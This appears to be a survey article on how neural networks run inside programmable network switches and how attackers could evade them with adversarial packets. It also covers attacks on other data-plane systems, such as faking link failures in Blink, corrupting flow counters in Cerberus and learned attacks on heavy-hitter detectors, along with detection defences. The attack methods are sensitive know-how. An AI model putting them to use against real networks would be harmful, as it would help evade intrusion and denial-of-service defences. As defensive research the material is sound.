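# Adversarial examples against neural networks in programmable network hardware

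## How a switch runs a neural network, and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. Since 2018, researchers have also been putting small neural networks into the network hardware that carries Internet traffic, namely switches and network cards. A model there can classify packets as they pass, for example as benign or malicious. The model's input comes from the packets, and whoever sends a packet writes most of its bits. An attacker can therefore try changing the packets until the model labels malicious traffic benign, which security researchers call evasion.

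Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header (addresses, length, protocol and so on) and a payload that carries the content. A switch receives a packet on one port, looks up where it should go and sends it out on another. The switch has two parts. The data plane handles every packet at the full speed of the link, called line rate. The control plane is slower software that runs on an ordinary processor and fills in the tables and settings the data plane uses.

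### Inside a programmable switch

The manufacturer of a conventional switch fixes what its data plane can do. A programmable switch lets the operator reprogram the data plane, usually in a language called P4. The survey *Programmable Data Planes for Network Security* (Singh, Acharya and Kwon, 2025) puts the packet-processing speed of these chips at roughly a hundred times that of a typical CPU. Servers can use a smaller device called a SmartNIC, a network card with its own programmable data plane.

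A packet entering the chip goes first to the parser, which copies out the header fields. The P4 program specifies where each field starts and how long it is. Singh and colleagues point out that the parser is too simple to handle even HTTP, whose fields can be optional and reordered. The copied fields go into the packet header vector, a block of working memory that travels with the packet through a fixed row of stages. Each stage has lookup tables in its own small memory and an array of tiny processors. The stage looks up a value from the vector, such as the destination address, and the matching table entry supplies an instruction. The instruction might be to choose an output port, lower the time-to-live counter by one, or drop the packet. After the last stage, a deparser reassembles the packet.

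The processors are fast because they do little beyond bitwise logic, shifts and simple integer arithmetic. They have no floating point or loops, so a program that needs to process a packet again has to send it back through the whole pipeline. Memory is also limited. *Towards Practical and Usable In-network Classification* (Zhu, Chen and Kim, 2025) describes Intel's Tofino 2, a well-known programmable chip, as moving on the order of ten terabits of data a second, with on the order of ten megabytes of memory and fewer than two dozen stages.

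*In-network Neural Networks* (Siracusano and Bifulco, 2018) argues for running neural networks on switches because they can save memory. A switch's lookup tables need an entry for every value or pattern they must recognise. The memory for these tables already takes up more than half of a switching chip, while the circuits that do the computing take up less than a tenth. A neural network can replace a long table with a compact function fitted to it, which needs less memory but more computation.

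### A neuron without multiplication

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through an activation function. The switch does not have the resources for these multiplications. A binary neural network (BNN) avoids them by restricting every weight and every activation (a neuron's output, which the next layer takes as input) to +1 or −1.

Write +1 as the bit 1 and −1 as the bit 0. The product of two such values is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ, and a single logic operation, XNOR, computes exactly that. Suppose a neuron has N inputs and p of them agree with their weights. The sum of the products is then

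p − (N − p) = 2p − N.

The activation function is the sign of this sum, which is zero or more exactly when p is at least N/2. So the neuron only has to count the 1 bits in the XNOR result, an operation called popcount, and compare the count with N/2.

Suppose a neuron has eight inputs, with input 10110010 and weights 11010110. XNOR gives 10011011, which contains five 1s. This is above the threshold of four, so the neuron outputs 1.

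Training happens outside the data plane. The usual method, which follows a gradient to adjust the weights in small steps, doesn't work directly on a BNN because a function that jumps between two values has no useful gradient. Qin, Poularakis and colleagues (2020), who built an attack detector of this kind in *Line-Speed and Scalable Intrusion Detection at the Network Edge via Federated Learning*, keep a second copy of the network with ordinary 32-bit weights in the control plane and train that copy. The controller then writes only the signs of the weights into the switch, and the data plane runs only the forward pass, the computation from input to output.

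### N2Net, step by step

Siracusano and Bifulco called their system N2Net. It takes a description of a fully connected BNN (how many layers, how many neurons in each) and generates the P4 program that runs it. The weights sit in the memory of the stages. The input bits sit in the packet header, where the parser finds them. Each layer then takes five steps:

1. Replication: the chip copies the input bits into the header vector once for every neuron that it will compute in parallel.
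2. XNOR and duplication: the processors XNOR each copy with the weights of one neuron, and write every result twice.
3. Popcount: the chip counts the 1 bits in each result.
4. Sign: it compares each count with half the input length and stores a single bit, the neuron's output.
5. Folding: it gathers the single bits into one string, which serves as the input of the next layer.

Popcount takes most of the stages because the chip has no instruction for it, so N2Net adds up the bits in a tree. For the result above, 10011011, it would first add neighbouring bits to get 1, 1, 1 and 2, then add neighbours again to get 2 and 3, and once more to get 5. Each level of the tree takes two stages, one to shift and mask the bits so that the numbers line up and one to add them. N2Net writes the XNOR results twice because a stage can perform only one operation on each field of the header vector, and the left-hand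 and right-hand numbers need different treatment before the chip can add them.

A tree over N bits has log2(N) levels and takes two stages per level, or 2 log2(N) stages in total. XNOR, sign and folding take one stage each. A neuron with N inputs therefore needs 3 + 2 log2(N) stages, plus one for replication if several neurons run in parallel.

The chip that Siracusano and Bifulco took as their model has 32 stages and a header vector of 512 bytes, or 4,096 bits. Since the duplication step needs two copies of everything, only half of the vector is available for input, and a neuron can have at most 2,048 input bits. Narrower inputs leave room for more neurons at once:

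| Input bits | Neurons in parallel | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 12 |
| 32 | 64 | 14 |
| 64 | 32 | 16 |
| 256 | 8 | 20 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 24 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 25 |

A pipeline of this type processes 960 million packets a second. Every packet goes through every stage anyway, so a BNN that fits in the stages runs once per packet without reducing throughput. Siracusano and Bifulco's example network reads 32 bits, enough for a packet's destination address, and has 64 neurons in its first layer and 32 in its second.

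The first layer of Siracusano and Bifulco's example has 32 × 64 weights and the second has 64 × 32, so the whole model is 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. According to the table, the first layer takes 14 stages and the second takes 16. Together they use 30 of the 32 stages, and the switch still has to forward packets. Singh and colleagues report a similar result on real hardware, where a BNN with layers of 64 and 32 neurons uses an entire Tofino. Siracusano and Bifulco give no task or accuracy for their example, so it shows what fits on the chip but not how well such a model would classify anything.

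They also thought chip makers could fix much of this with small hardware changes. A built-in popcount for 32-bit numbers would cut the 12 to 25 stages to between 5 and 10 and make the duplication unnecessary. They estimated that dedicated circuitry for BNNs would take up under 3 to 5% of the chip's area.

### What the models are for, and what they read

Siracusano and Bifulco suggested that a BNN could hold very large lists of addresses to block or admit during a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with traffic to disable it. They also suggested that it could write a hint into the packet header for the server behind the switch, for example to help spread the load.

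Later systems mostly do traffic classification, which means labelling packets or flows. A flow is the set of packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol. In *Re-architecting Traffic Analysis with Neural Network Interface Cards*, Siracusano, Galea and colleagues (2022) moved neural networks from switches to SmartNICs with a system called N3IC. They tried it on three tasks: recognising which kind of household or office device a flow comes from, detecting anomalies (flows that belong to attacks or port scans), and estimating which queues in a data centre are congested. The last task has no obvious adversary. They expect anomaly detection to work as a coarse filter, where the card flags suspicious flows and a slower, more resource-intensive system examines only those, so an attack flow that the card misses gets no second check.

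Whether such a model takes its input from one packet or from a whole flow matters a lot to an attacker trying to fool it. Qin and colleagues built both kinds of model, which makes them easy to compare.

The header model takes the source and destination addresses, the two ports, the protocol number and the packet length, for a total of 120 bits. It needs no memory of earlier packets, so it can label even the first one. It was tested on a public collection of traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines controlled by one person. The BNN reached 94.5% accuracy, against 95.3% for the same network with 32-bit weights. The flow model takes the destination port and the running totals of packets and bytes in both directions, for a total of 144 bits. On a different dataset, it reached 98.3%, against 98.9% with 32-bit weights. The coarser arithmetic therefore lowered accuracy by less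 than one percentage point in both cases.

The 94.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because the header model's recall was 0.766. Qin and colleagues define a false negative as a benign packet that the switch wrongly blocks. By that definition, the switch would discard about 23% of the benign packets in the test, even if no attacker tried to fool the model. However, the test set deliberately contains a wider variety of traffic than the training set.

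In their design, the BNN runs only on packets whose flow has no entry in the switch's flow table. Once the BNN has labelled a packet, the switch adds an entry and treats later packets of that flow the same way without running the BNN again. One wrong label at the start can therefore let the rest of the flow through. In a run of 2,000 packets, about 5% went through the BNN.

N3IC takes flow features as input, which the card computes from a flow's packets as they pass. These include the number of packets and bytes, the mean packet size, and the mean gap between packets. Device recognition uses 17 features. Anomaly detection adds three more that are computed across flows, such as the number of flows from a single source address. Each feature gets a fixed number of bits, and the card joins their binary forms into one 256-bit input. For example, a time-to-live value of 253 enters the model as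 11111101. The card runs the model when a condition is met, typically when a flow reaches a set number of packets.

A sender can set header fields directly, although some must be correct for the packet to arrive. Flow features are harder to control. To change the mean packet size, the sender has to change the sizes of actual packets, which also changes the byte count. A classifier that uses flow features has to wait for those packets, so it misses the beginning of an attack. Singh and colleagues also warn that an attacker can exhaust a switch's memory by opening more flows than the switch can track.

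N3IC's smallest anomaly detector takes 1.2 kilobytes of memory. It classified 91.1% of flows correctly and caught 95.1% of the malicious ones, but it also flagged 15.9% of the good ones. That false alarm rate would be far too high for a device that blocks traffic outright, but it may be fine for a filter in front of a better detector. *Running Neural Network Inference on the NIC* (Siracusano, Galea and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports 1.8 million flows classified per second while the cards forwarded 40 gigabits a second, with nearly all results ready within 42 microseconds on a commercial Netronome card.

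Many in-network classifiers use decision trees instead of neural networks. A decision tree classifies by a series of yes-or-no comparisons, which map neatly onto lookup tables. Singh and colleagues conclude that trees do better, citing F1 scores (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 95 to 100 for forests of trees and 84 to 91 for BNNs on standard datasets of attack traffic. Siracusano and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well when trees were limited to ten levels and forests to five trees. They argue for the BNN partly because trees run best in a special, expensive kind of memory that network cards often lack.

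### What counts as an adversarial example

The modern study of adversarial examples began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for small changes to correctly classified images that would maximise a network's error. They found changes that a person could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image.

In symbols, let f be the classifier, x an input and d a change to it. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

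f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with d in D(x),

where D(x) is the set of changes that the attacker can afford to make to x. Evasion is the special case in which f(x) is "malicious" and f(x + d) is "benign".

What counts as an adversarial example depends on which changes D(x) allows. In work on images, these are nearly always small changes. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the usual case, in which the distance between the original and the changed input is very small and the two look identical to the human eye. Changes to packets don't need to be invisible, because nobody inspects packets by eye, but the packets must still reach their target and do the damage they were meant to do. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its guide to attacks on machine learning that methods made for images tend to produce infeasible examples when researchers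 apply them to network data.

In the earlier eight-input neuron example, the input 10110010 agreed with the weights in five positions, and the neuron outputs 1 when at least four agree. A change d here means flipping some of the input bits. Flipping a bit that agrees lowers the count by one, so the attacker needs to flip any two of the bits at positions 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 to change the output to 0. An attacker who controls only the last two bits can change the input to 10110001, which agrees with the weights in three positions, so the output becomes 0. If the attacker controls only positions 2, 3 and 6, the output stays 1, because those bits already disagree and flipping them raises the count. The model and the input are the same in both cases, so the different results come from the difference in D(x).

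On this hardware, a change that takes an attacker almost no effort can also flip many of the bits a BNN computes on, while a change that takes a lot of effort can flip only a few. Suppose a flow has 127 packets and the model stores the packet count in eight bits, as 01111111. One more packet makes the count 128, or 10000000, which flips all eight bits. Going from 128 to 129 flips only one.

For larger models nobody can read the right flips off the weights by eye. The standard method uses the gradient, which says how much the model's error would rise if each input value moved a little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe, which moves every input value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the error:

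d = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to x).

They attributed the success of such attacks to neural networks being close to linear. If every input to a weighted sum shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of inputs, changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the sum. The BNNs that classify traffic in the systems above read between 120 and 256 bits, and each bit can only flip or stay the same, not shift by a small ε.

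### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients or work out the flips as in the example. NIST describes this as a strong assumption that is useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model's weights but can often send it inputs and observe what it does with them. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows which features the model uses but not its weights.

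A surrogate model is an attacker's copy or imitation of the target model. The attacker trains it, runs a white-box attack on it, and then sends the resulting adversarial examples to the target.

An adversarial example transfers when it fools a model other than the one it was made on. At the start of research on adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues found that a change to an image that fooled one network also fooled a second network they had trained on different data. If adversarial examples transfer to a network running on a switch, keeping its weights secret protects it much less than one might hope.

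### What is on sale and what is still a prototype

Nearly everything described so far is research. Qin and colleagues ran their tests mainly on a software switch, a program that imitates the hardware, and also wrote a version for a Netronome SmartNIC. N3IC ran on a commercially available Netronome card and on the NetFPGA, a prototyping board. At the end of 2025, Zhu and colleagues still judged current in-network classifiers impractical for network operators. Their proposed remedy handles decision trees, forests and support vector machines (a simpler, older type of classifier), but not neural networks.

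Research in this area is active. *Chimera* (2026) reports that researchers can now run lightweight models at line rate, but that large neural models are fragile under such rigid hardware limits. *RIGEL* (2026) spreads graph neural networks, which work on data structured as linked points, over several switches to diagnose faults in optical equipment. It cites three systems from 2025 alone: Quark for convolutional networks, Pegasus for deep learning in general and MUTA for several tasks at once.

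Intel has stopped selling Tofino, the best-known chip for this kind of work. Converge Digest's *Intel cuts network switching development and Pathfinder for RISC-V* (2023) reported that Intel would stop developing its switch chips, including Tofino, to save money. When alvin2022 asked the P4 community's forum for alternatives in *Suggestion for p4 programmable switches other than Intel Tofino*, the reply was that Intel would keep making, selling and supporting the existing models. But a later reply in another thread there, *Intel(r) Tofino(tm) Family, TNA, and P4Studio questions* (2022), says that Intel no longer sells Tofino or Tofino 2, and that after 1 January 2026 it would stop giving owners the driver software they need to run a real board. *Need Help Configuring Tofino1 Switch*, a thread from around that time, says sales ended almost two years earlier. Intel's support staff told a customer,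 jtn01, that support and spare parts had ended as well.

Researchers can keep testing classifiers and attacks on Tofino because used switches are still sold and Intel has released much of the software as open source, including a simulator that runs Tofino programs. But an operator who wants to install a new security device has little reason to choose a chip that no longer has a supplier.

The clearest commercial case of a neural network in a switch is Broadcom's Trident 5-X12, a 16-terabit switch chip with a neural network engine called NetGNT. Broadcom (2023) announced the chip as the first of its kind and was already shipping it to selected customers. NetGNT has its own circuitry next to the packet pipeline, whereas N2Net has to fit into the pipeline's stages. It looks for patterns across many packets and ports. Broadcom's main example is a non-malicious pattern, the sudden convergence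 of many flows on one port, which causes congestion.

The engine can also be used for security. In Gazettabyte's *Broadcom's taps AI to improve switch chip traffic analysis*, Broadcom's product manager Robin Grindley mentions spotting the start of a denial-of-service attack. The engine can take packet headers as input, or measurements the pipeline already makes. The customer trains the model on labelled traffic and loads the weights into the chip. When the model detects the pattern it was trained to recognise, the chip can drop the packets, change their priority or send their headers to a central analyser. An outsider's packets could therefore be input to a model that can cause traffic to be dropped, which is the situation that concerns evasion researchers.

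At the launch, however, Grindley said that no customer had yet trained the engine, and Broadcom had no performance figures to show. The launch shows that the hardware is a product, but not whether anyone runs a security model on it. Broadcom's announcement also doesn't give the network's size or the precision of its weights, so findings about binary networks may not apply to it.

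## The case that traffic from the open Internet leaves these networks exposed

In the 1960s, some people made free long-distance calls with electronic devices called blue boxes. Telephone exchanges controlled calls with audio tones that travelled on the same line as the callers' voices. A blue box played the tones for starting and ending a call, and the exchange could not distinguish them from genuine ones. The telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach.

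*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) argues that computer networks have so far had much the same protection. An ordinary control plane computes routes independently of the traffic that the data plane forwards. To change those routes, an attacker has to get into the control plane first, for example by announcing false routes in BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Such attacks happen, but few people have access to a router that takes part in BGP.

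Separating the control plane from the data plane also makes networks slow to react. After a failure, the control plane can keep sending packets down a dead path for hundreds of seconds. Researchers have therefore proposed networks in which the data plane monitors traffic for signs of trouble and responds at once. Meier and colleagues point out that anyone who can send packets in such a network can also send false signs. A switch that drops packets when a neural network labels them malicious has the same weakness.

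### What each attacker can change

Meier and colleagues describe three attackers. The weakest controls one or more hosts (ordinary computers on the network) and can send any packets from them. A man in the middle controls a link and can record, change, delay or drop the traffic that crosses it, but cannot break encryption. An attacker with an operator's access controls the whole network, perhaps after tricking a real operator into handing over a password.

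All three know everything about the system, including its code and parameter values, except for secrets such as cryptographic keys. This standard assumption in security research, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, keeps designers from relying on secrecy. A neural network's parameter values are its weights, so every attack on one is a white-box attack under this assumption. A stranger on the Internet would usually know much less about the system at the start.

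Such a system's decisions depend on its algorithm and its state, which is whatever it has stored about the traffic. Only the operator can change the algorithm, but the other two attackers can change the state. In a switch that runs a BNN, the weights are part of the algorithm and the flow counters are part of the state.

Ranjitha K, Panna and colleagues (2025) show in *Securing In-Network Traffic Control Systems with P4Auth* how an attacker might reach the algorithm. They scanned SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, on a Tofino machine and found 382 known vulnerabilities in 15 of its components, 139 of them rated high or critical. An attacker who got in through one of these could alter the messages that the controller sends to the data plane. If those messages carried a model's weights, the attacker could replace the model and would not need adversarial examples. P4Auth uses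 secret keys to authenticate messages between the controller and the data plane, and between switches. It doesn't cover ordinary traffic, and could hardly do so, because strangers on the Internet don't have a key. The argument about open traffic therefore mainly concerns the host attacker.

Meier and colleagues devote two sentences to neural networks in the data plane. They say that researchers can now run a BNN there, and that neural networks, because they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, are "particularly exposed in a setting where anyone can inject inputs over the Internet".

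This is an inference. The paper doesn't test an attack on a neural network, and the work it cites for the vulnerability is a survey of attacks on computer vision. Both premises are sound, but the conclusion also requires that the changes an outsider can feasibly make to real packets (the set D(x) in the definition above) include one that changes the model's answer. Meier and colleagues don't examine that, though they do show how easily an outsider can mislead a simpler system.

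### Faking a link failure

The system, Blink, runs in programmable switches and reroutes traffic when a link further along the path fails. When a link fails, many senders stop receiving acknowledgments and retransmit their packets at about the same time. Blink monitors a sample of 64 flows for each block of destination addresses, and if half of them retransmit, it moves that block's traffic to another path.

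The sample's 64 places are cells in the switch's memory, and a hash of a flow's addresses, ports and protocol determines which cell it can occupy. A flow keeps its cell until it ends or sends no packets for two seconds. Every 8.5 minutes, Blink empties all the cells and starts again.

The attacker sends flows that never stop sending packets. Legitimate flows keep leaving their cells, and whenever a malicious flow enters an empty cell, it stays. Once malicious flows hold at least 32 cells, the attacker has them send duplicate packets, and Blink infers a failure that never happened. The attacker doesn't need to open real connections, because Blink checks only for retransmissions. Blink could then move the traffic to a slower path or to one the attacker controls.

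Meier and colleagues model this with a short formula. Let q be the malicious share of the flows and r the average time that a legitimate flow keeps its cell. After t seconds, a cell has had about t/r chances to change hands, so the probability that a malicious flow holds it is

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(t/r).

In one recorded trace of Internet traffic, r was 8.37 seconds. With q = 0.0525, the formula predicts that malicious flows will occupy about 62 of the 64 cells by the time Blink resets.

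They then ran Blink's actual P4 program in a simulated network with 2,000 legitimate flows and 105 malicious ones, which they count as 5.25%. Malicious flows took about 200 seconds to fill half the sample. Their other figures are lower. The formula as printed gives about 108 seconds for the expected number of malicious flows to reach 32, and the caption of their graph gives 172 seconds. The simulation result is the safest to rely on because it came from the real program, but all three figures are well under the 510 seconds the attacker has.

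Meier and colleagues think a small botnet could supply five per cent of the traffic to a popular destination, though that is a lot of traffic. They also describe attacks on a system that tunes video streaming and on a protocol that sets sending rates, but they report experiments only on Blink.

Blink takes 64 bits, one for each monitored flow, counts the 1s and compares the count with 32. A single BNN neuron with 64 inputs and every weight set to +1 would compute the same thing. Because every input counts in the same direction, the attacker knows in advance that each captured cell helps. In a trained classifier, some weights are +1 and others −1, and further layers follow, so an attacker who can change the inputs still has to find out which changes help. The Blink attack is good evidence that outsiders can control a data plane's inputs, but it does not show that they can find the right inputs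 to attack a neural network.

### Detecting the fake failure

In *Anomaly Detection in In-Network Fast ReRoute Systems* (2024), Pathak, Harish S A and colleagues repeated the attack with malicious flows mixed into recorded Internet traffic. Starting all the malicious flows at once failed, even in large numbers, because Blink takes new flows into its sample too slowly. Adding them gradually worked much better. For one block of addresses, adding three flows per second triggered a reroute in under 50 seconds, with 144 malicious flows in total, about 1% of the number of legitimate flows. Where congestion was already causing many retransmissions, the attacker needed only about 0.2%.

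So the attack can require even fewer resources than Meier and colleagues found. But Pathak and colleagues also found a way to detect it. Most legitimate flows that retransmit stay in Blink's sample for 8 to 12 seconds, while malicious flows have to stay longer for the attack to work. Every 0.6 seconds, their detector compares how long flows have been in the sample to the durations expected during a genuine failure. It uses a chi-squared test, which measures how far observed counts are from expected ones.

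The detector flagged all 600 time windows in which an attack was under way, and it raised the alarm before Blink rerouted any traffic. In traffic without attacks, it gave a false alarm in 0.3% of windows. At 0.6 seconds per window, that is about one false alarm every three minutes for each block of addresses. This might be acceptable if an alarm only sends traffic for closer inspection, but it would be a nuisance if every alarm switched Blink off.

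There is good reason to expect this defence to hold up, because the attack depends on malicious flows staying in the sample longer than legitimate ones. If they left as quickly, they would hold only about 5% of the cells, the same as their share of the traffic, so an attacker who shortens them to avoid detection gives up most of the advantage. But Pathak and colleagues did not test an attacker who looks for a compromise between holding cells and avoiding detection. Their detector also runs in the control plane, and they had not yet built it on a real device.

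The researchers had more trouble with RouteScout, which chooses between paths by measuring how long connections take to open. An attacker can fake slow connections to make a good path look bad. The first version of the detector missed many of these attacks when the fake delays were only two or four times the average. After they divided the shortest delays into finer ranges, the detector missed none.

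A neural classifier would be harder to protect in this way. With Blink, the defenders could work out one thing that every successful attack must do, but an adversarial example may depend on small changes to several features at once, each of which might look normal.

### Corrupting the features

An attacker can also corrupt the numbers that go into the decision rule without changing the rule. Flow features come from counters and timers in the switch's memory. If these are wrong, even a perfect classifier can give the wrong label.

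Wang, Mittal and Rexford (2022), in *Data-Plane Security Applications in Adversarial Settings*, examined five security applications for programmable switches and found ways to defeat all of them. They worked out the attacks from the applications' source code and designs. The attacks are well argued, but the paper reports no tests on a switch and so gives no measured success rates.

Some of the weaknesses affect any device that monitors traffic from the middle of a network. Such a device cannot reliably detect packets with a forged source address. It usually follows a simplified version of the protocols that the computers at either end use. It also has no information about whether the receiving computer accepted or discarded a packet.

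The tight limits of switch hardware then push developers into further compromises, and Wang and colleagues list six:

- They group packets too coarsely, for example by source address alone.
- They skip checks on whether a packet is valid.
- They leave out parts of a protocol's specification.
- They use weak hash functions.
- They store data in compact structures that an attacker can fill with junk.
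- They let outsiders trigger slow work in the control plane.

NetWarden, the case closest to a neural classifier, checks the timing of packets for hidden messages. Suppose a compromised server leaks data by waiting one second between packets to send a 1. NetWarden would detect the unusual gaps. But if the server sends an extra packet with a wrong checksum halfway through each gap, NetWarden measures gaps of half a second. It doesn't verify the checksum, because a checksum covers the payload, which current switches cannot easily process. The receiver discards the bad packets and still reads the message.

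This also applies to classifiers that read flow features, such as N3IC's models. For example, an attacker could add a 100-byte packet with a bad checksum halfway through each gap in a flow that sends a 1,000-byte packet every second. If the device counts the added packets, the mean packet size falls to 550 bytes and the mean gap to half a second, while the receiving program gets the same data. Such junk packets enlarge D(x), but the attacker still has to find a combination of features that the model labels benign, and junk packets cannot lower a count.

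An attacker can also add packets to a stranger's flow by forging the right header fields, including addresses, because most data-plane applications assume that all of a flow's packets are genuine. Wang and colleagues note that this can make legitimate traffic look malicious, or malicious traffic look legitimate. If a classifier blocks the traffic it flags, an attacker could use this to cut off an innocent user.

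P4RTT, which measures the delay between a packet and its acknowledgement, has a similar weakness. Operators can use it to detect when an attacker has diverted traffic onto a longer path. But it accepts the first matching acknowledgement, so the attacker can send a forged one early and make the delay look normal.

An attacker can defeat NetHCF by corrupting what it learns from traffic. NetHCF is designed to block packets with forged source addresses by recording how many network hops packets from each address normally take. To avoid learning from forgeries, it records the hop count only after a connection has opened properly. But an attacker who controls one computer inside the network can fake both sides of the connection setup and plant a false count. NetHCF then lets forged packets through and blocks the real owner of the address. It keeps one entry per source address to save memory, so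 the block applies to the whole protected network. The BNNs described earlier are trained outside the data plane and don't learn from each packet, so this attack would matter to them only if someone retrained them on traffic the switch had collected.

The last two applications protect servers from SYN floods, in which an attacker sends huge numbers of requests to open connections. The switch answers each request with a number that only a genuine client should receive, and admits the client if it sends the right number back. A secure hash function would make the number hard to guess, but the switches offer only CRC, an error-detecting code that is easy to reverse. After receiving one reply, an attacker can calculate valid numbers for any forged address.

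A traffic classifier may use the same hash functions to decide where to store each flow's counters. If the program doesn't check for collisions, two flows that are assigned the same location share their counters. An attacker who can predict the hash could then choose ports to mix an attack flow's features with those of another flow.

### Overloading the memory

Some monitoring systems expect collisions and can untangle them. *ListGuard* (Harish S A, Vignesh S and colleagues, 2026) studied one structure that does this, the invertible Bloom lookup table. The table stores each flow in several cells, and each cell keeps a count of its flows and a combined value for their identities. To read the table, the control plane finds a cell that contains only one flow, records that flow and subtracts it from its other cells. This usually leaves another cell with a single flow, and the process repeats.

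Suppose flow A is in cells 1 and 3, B is in cells 2 and 5, and C is in cells 3 and 5. Cells 1 and 2 each contain one flow, so the control plane can start there and recover everything. If an attacker adds one flow that lands in cells 1 and 2, every occupied cell contains two flows and the control plane can't recover any of them.

Harish S A and colleagues tested this on FlowRadar, a system that uses such a table to monitor traffic. If 1 or 2% of flows were malicious, they could make more than half of the stored statistics unreadable. To target particular cells, an attacker must know the table's settings and track its contents in periods of about 280 milliseconds, which the researchers consider impractical in many cases. But attackers who knew none of this and sent random flows still made a noticeable share of the periods unreadable when 2 to 3% of flows were malicious. ListGuard, which the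 researchers prototyped on a Netronome SmartNIC, saves a sample of the colliding flows so that the control plane can restart the decoding.

An attack on the decoding step would deprive a neural classifier of its input if the classifier relies on statistics decoded from such a table. It would not affect N3IC, which computes features on the card as packets arrive, although too many flows could still fill N3IC's memory.

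The strongest test on real hardware was of Cerberus, a defence against denial-of-service attacks that runs on Tofino switches. In *On the Security Risks of Memory Adaptation and Augmentation*, Nam, Lim and colleagues (2026) attacked it with four kinds of flood at once. They first wrote a faster version of its control-plane software so that the results would not just reflect slow code. When the floods changed at random every eight seconds, this version adapted within eight seconds and then missed almost nothing.

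Cerberus saves memory by letting the counters for several kinds of flood share the same space. Each counter gets a few bits in the data plane. When one overflows, the switch sends a message to the control plane, which keeps the higher digits. Cerberus gives more bits to the counters that overflow most, and it resets the counts at regular intervals.

Nam and colleagues exploited each of these features in turn:

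| What the attacker does | Why the count goes wrong | Attack traffic missed |
|---|---|---|
| Makes many counters overflow at once | The control plane handles about 15,000 of 380,000 messages a second | about 78% |
| Inflates the other counters before starting the real flood | The counters for the real flood shrink to 5 bits and overflow constantly | about 50% |
| Keeps each pair of addresses below the limit until the next reset | No single count ever reaches the limit | nearly 100% |

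Losing one message does a lot of damage because each message represents many packets. A 10-bit counter overflows once every 1,024 packets and a 5-bit counter once every 32, so shrinking the counter from 10 bits to 5 produces 32 times as many messages for the same traffic. In the third attack, the researchers kept up the traffic volume by sending fewer, larger packets.

They also showed that an outsider can find the settings these attacks need. The attacker sends larger and larger bursts of packets through the switch to a computer that counts what arrives, until some go missing. This found the exact blocking limit in 97 of 100 trials. The reset timing was also easy to find, because developers usually tie it to a single bit of the switch's clock. One such bit changes every 8.59 seconds and another every 34.36, so only a few values are likely. The method found the length and number of the intervals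 in 96 of 100 trials, and their starting times to within a second.

It is reasonable, then, to assume that the attacker knows the settings of systems like Cerberus. The assumption is less clearly justified for neural networks. An attacker can find a limit, which is one number, by gradually raising the traffic, but this kind of search would not reveal the 4,096 weights in Siracusano and Bifulco's small example network.

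The damage to the counters carries over more easily, because a classifier that got its packet counts from a system like Cerberus would receive numbers that were far too low. Staying under a limit could also work against N3IC, which typically runs its model once a flow reaches a set number of packets. An attacker who split the traffic into shorter flows might avoid the model, although N3IC's features that count flows from the same source could reveal this. Nam and colleagues propose replacing Cerberus with Shield, which spreads the counts over several layers with different reset times.

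### An attacker that learns

In all these cases, a person found the weakness by studying the system. Da Dalt and Perrig (2026), in *Strategic Games and Zero Shot Attacks on Heavy-Hitter Network Flow Monitoring*, instead trained a neural network to find weaknesses. They targeted nine non-neural algorithms for detecting heavy hitters, which are flows that use far more bandwidth than most.

The experiments used a simulated switch with up to 1,000 flows at a time. The switch could limit only ten of them at once, so the detector had to choose which. A limited flow could send the equivalent of 40 full-size packets a second, and the rest had no limit. The attacking network controlled the timing and size of its packets. Its reward rose for data that arrived and fell for data that the switch dropped.

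The attacker learned to exceed the limit against every detector. The excess, measured as data that arrived minus data the switch dropped, ranged from 10% to 299%. With recorded Internet traffic as the background, it reached as much as 671%, probably because the attacker could hide behind other very large flows.

The 299% came from an attack on a detector called ElasticSketch. The attacker sent at a rate of 360 until the switch began limiting it, then slowed to 53. Because 53 is still above the limit of 40, the switch kept dropping some packets. When the drops stopped, the attacker could tell that the switch had moved on to another flow, so it sped up again.

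Da Dalt and Perrig also trained attackers that never learned which packets had arrived. Without this feedback, the attackers still beat all nine detectors, but the excess against ElasticSketch fell from 299% to 69%. A classifier that drops malicious packets would give an attacker similar feedback. N3IC's anomaly detector only flags suspicious flows, so the sender would learn less, at least at first.

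Da Dalt and Perrig then trained the attacker and the detector together, with each learning to counter the other's earlier strategies. This cut the excess against ElasticSketch from 299% to 139%, a factor of 2.2. The excess against ALBUS, which was a stronger detector to begin with, fell by a factor of only 1.3, from 85% to 64%. After joint training, the attacker could still use more than twice its allowed bandwidth against ElasticSketch.

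The attacker didn't need access to the real detector, either. Da Dalt and Perrig trained an attacker against a surrogate, a flexible neural network, then tested it on the nine detectors without further training. It exceeded the limit against every detector except HeavyKeeper, which lowers its counters over time in a way the surrogate could not reproduce.

They also found that detectors with better scores on ordinary traffic were no harder to exploit. They suggest that a detector tuned closely to normal traffic handles patterns outside it badly. This is a warning about neural classifiers too, because the accuracy figures for N3IC and for Qin and colleagues' models come from fixed datasets in which nobody was reacting to the classifier.

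The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Da Dalt and Perrig say that moving their trained attackers from the simulation to real networks would take a lot more engineering and computing power. Their attacker also had unusually few constraints, because its only goal was bandwidth and any pattern of packets would do. Someone trying to break into a server has to send particular data in a particular order, which leaves fewer ways to disguise the traffic.

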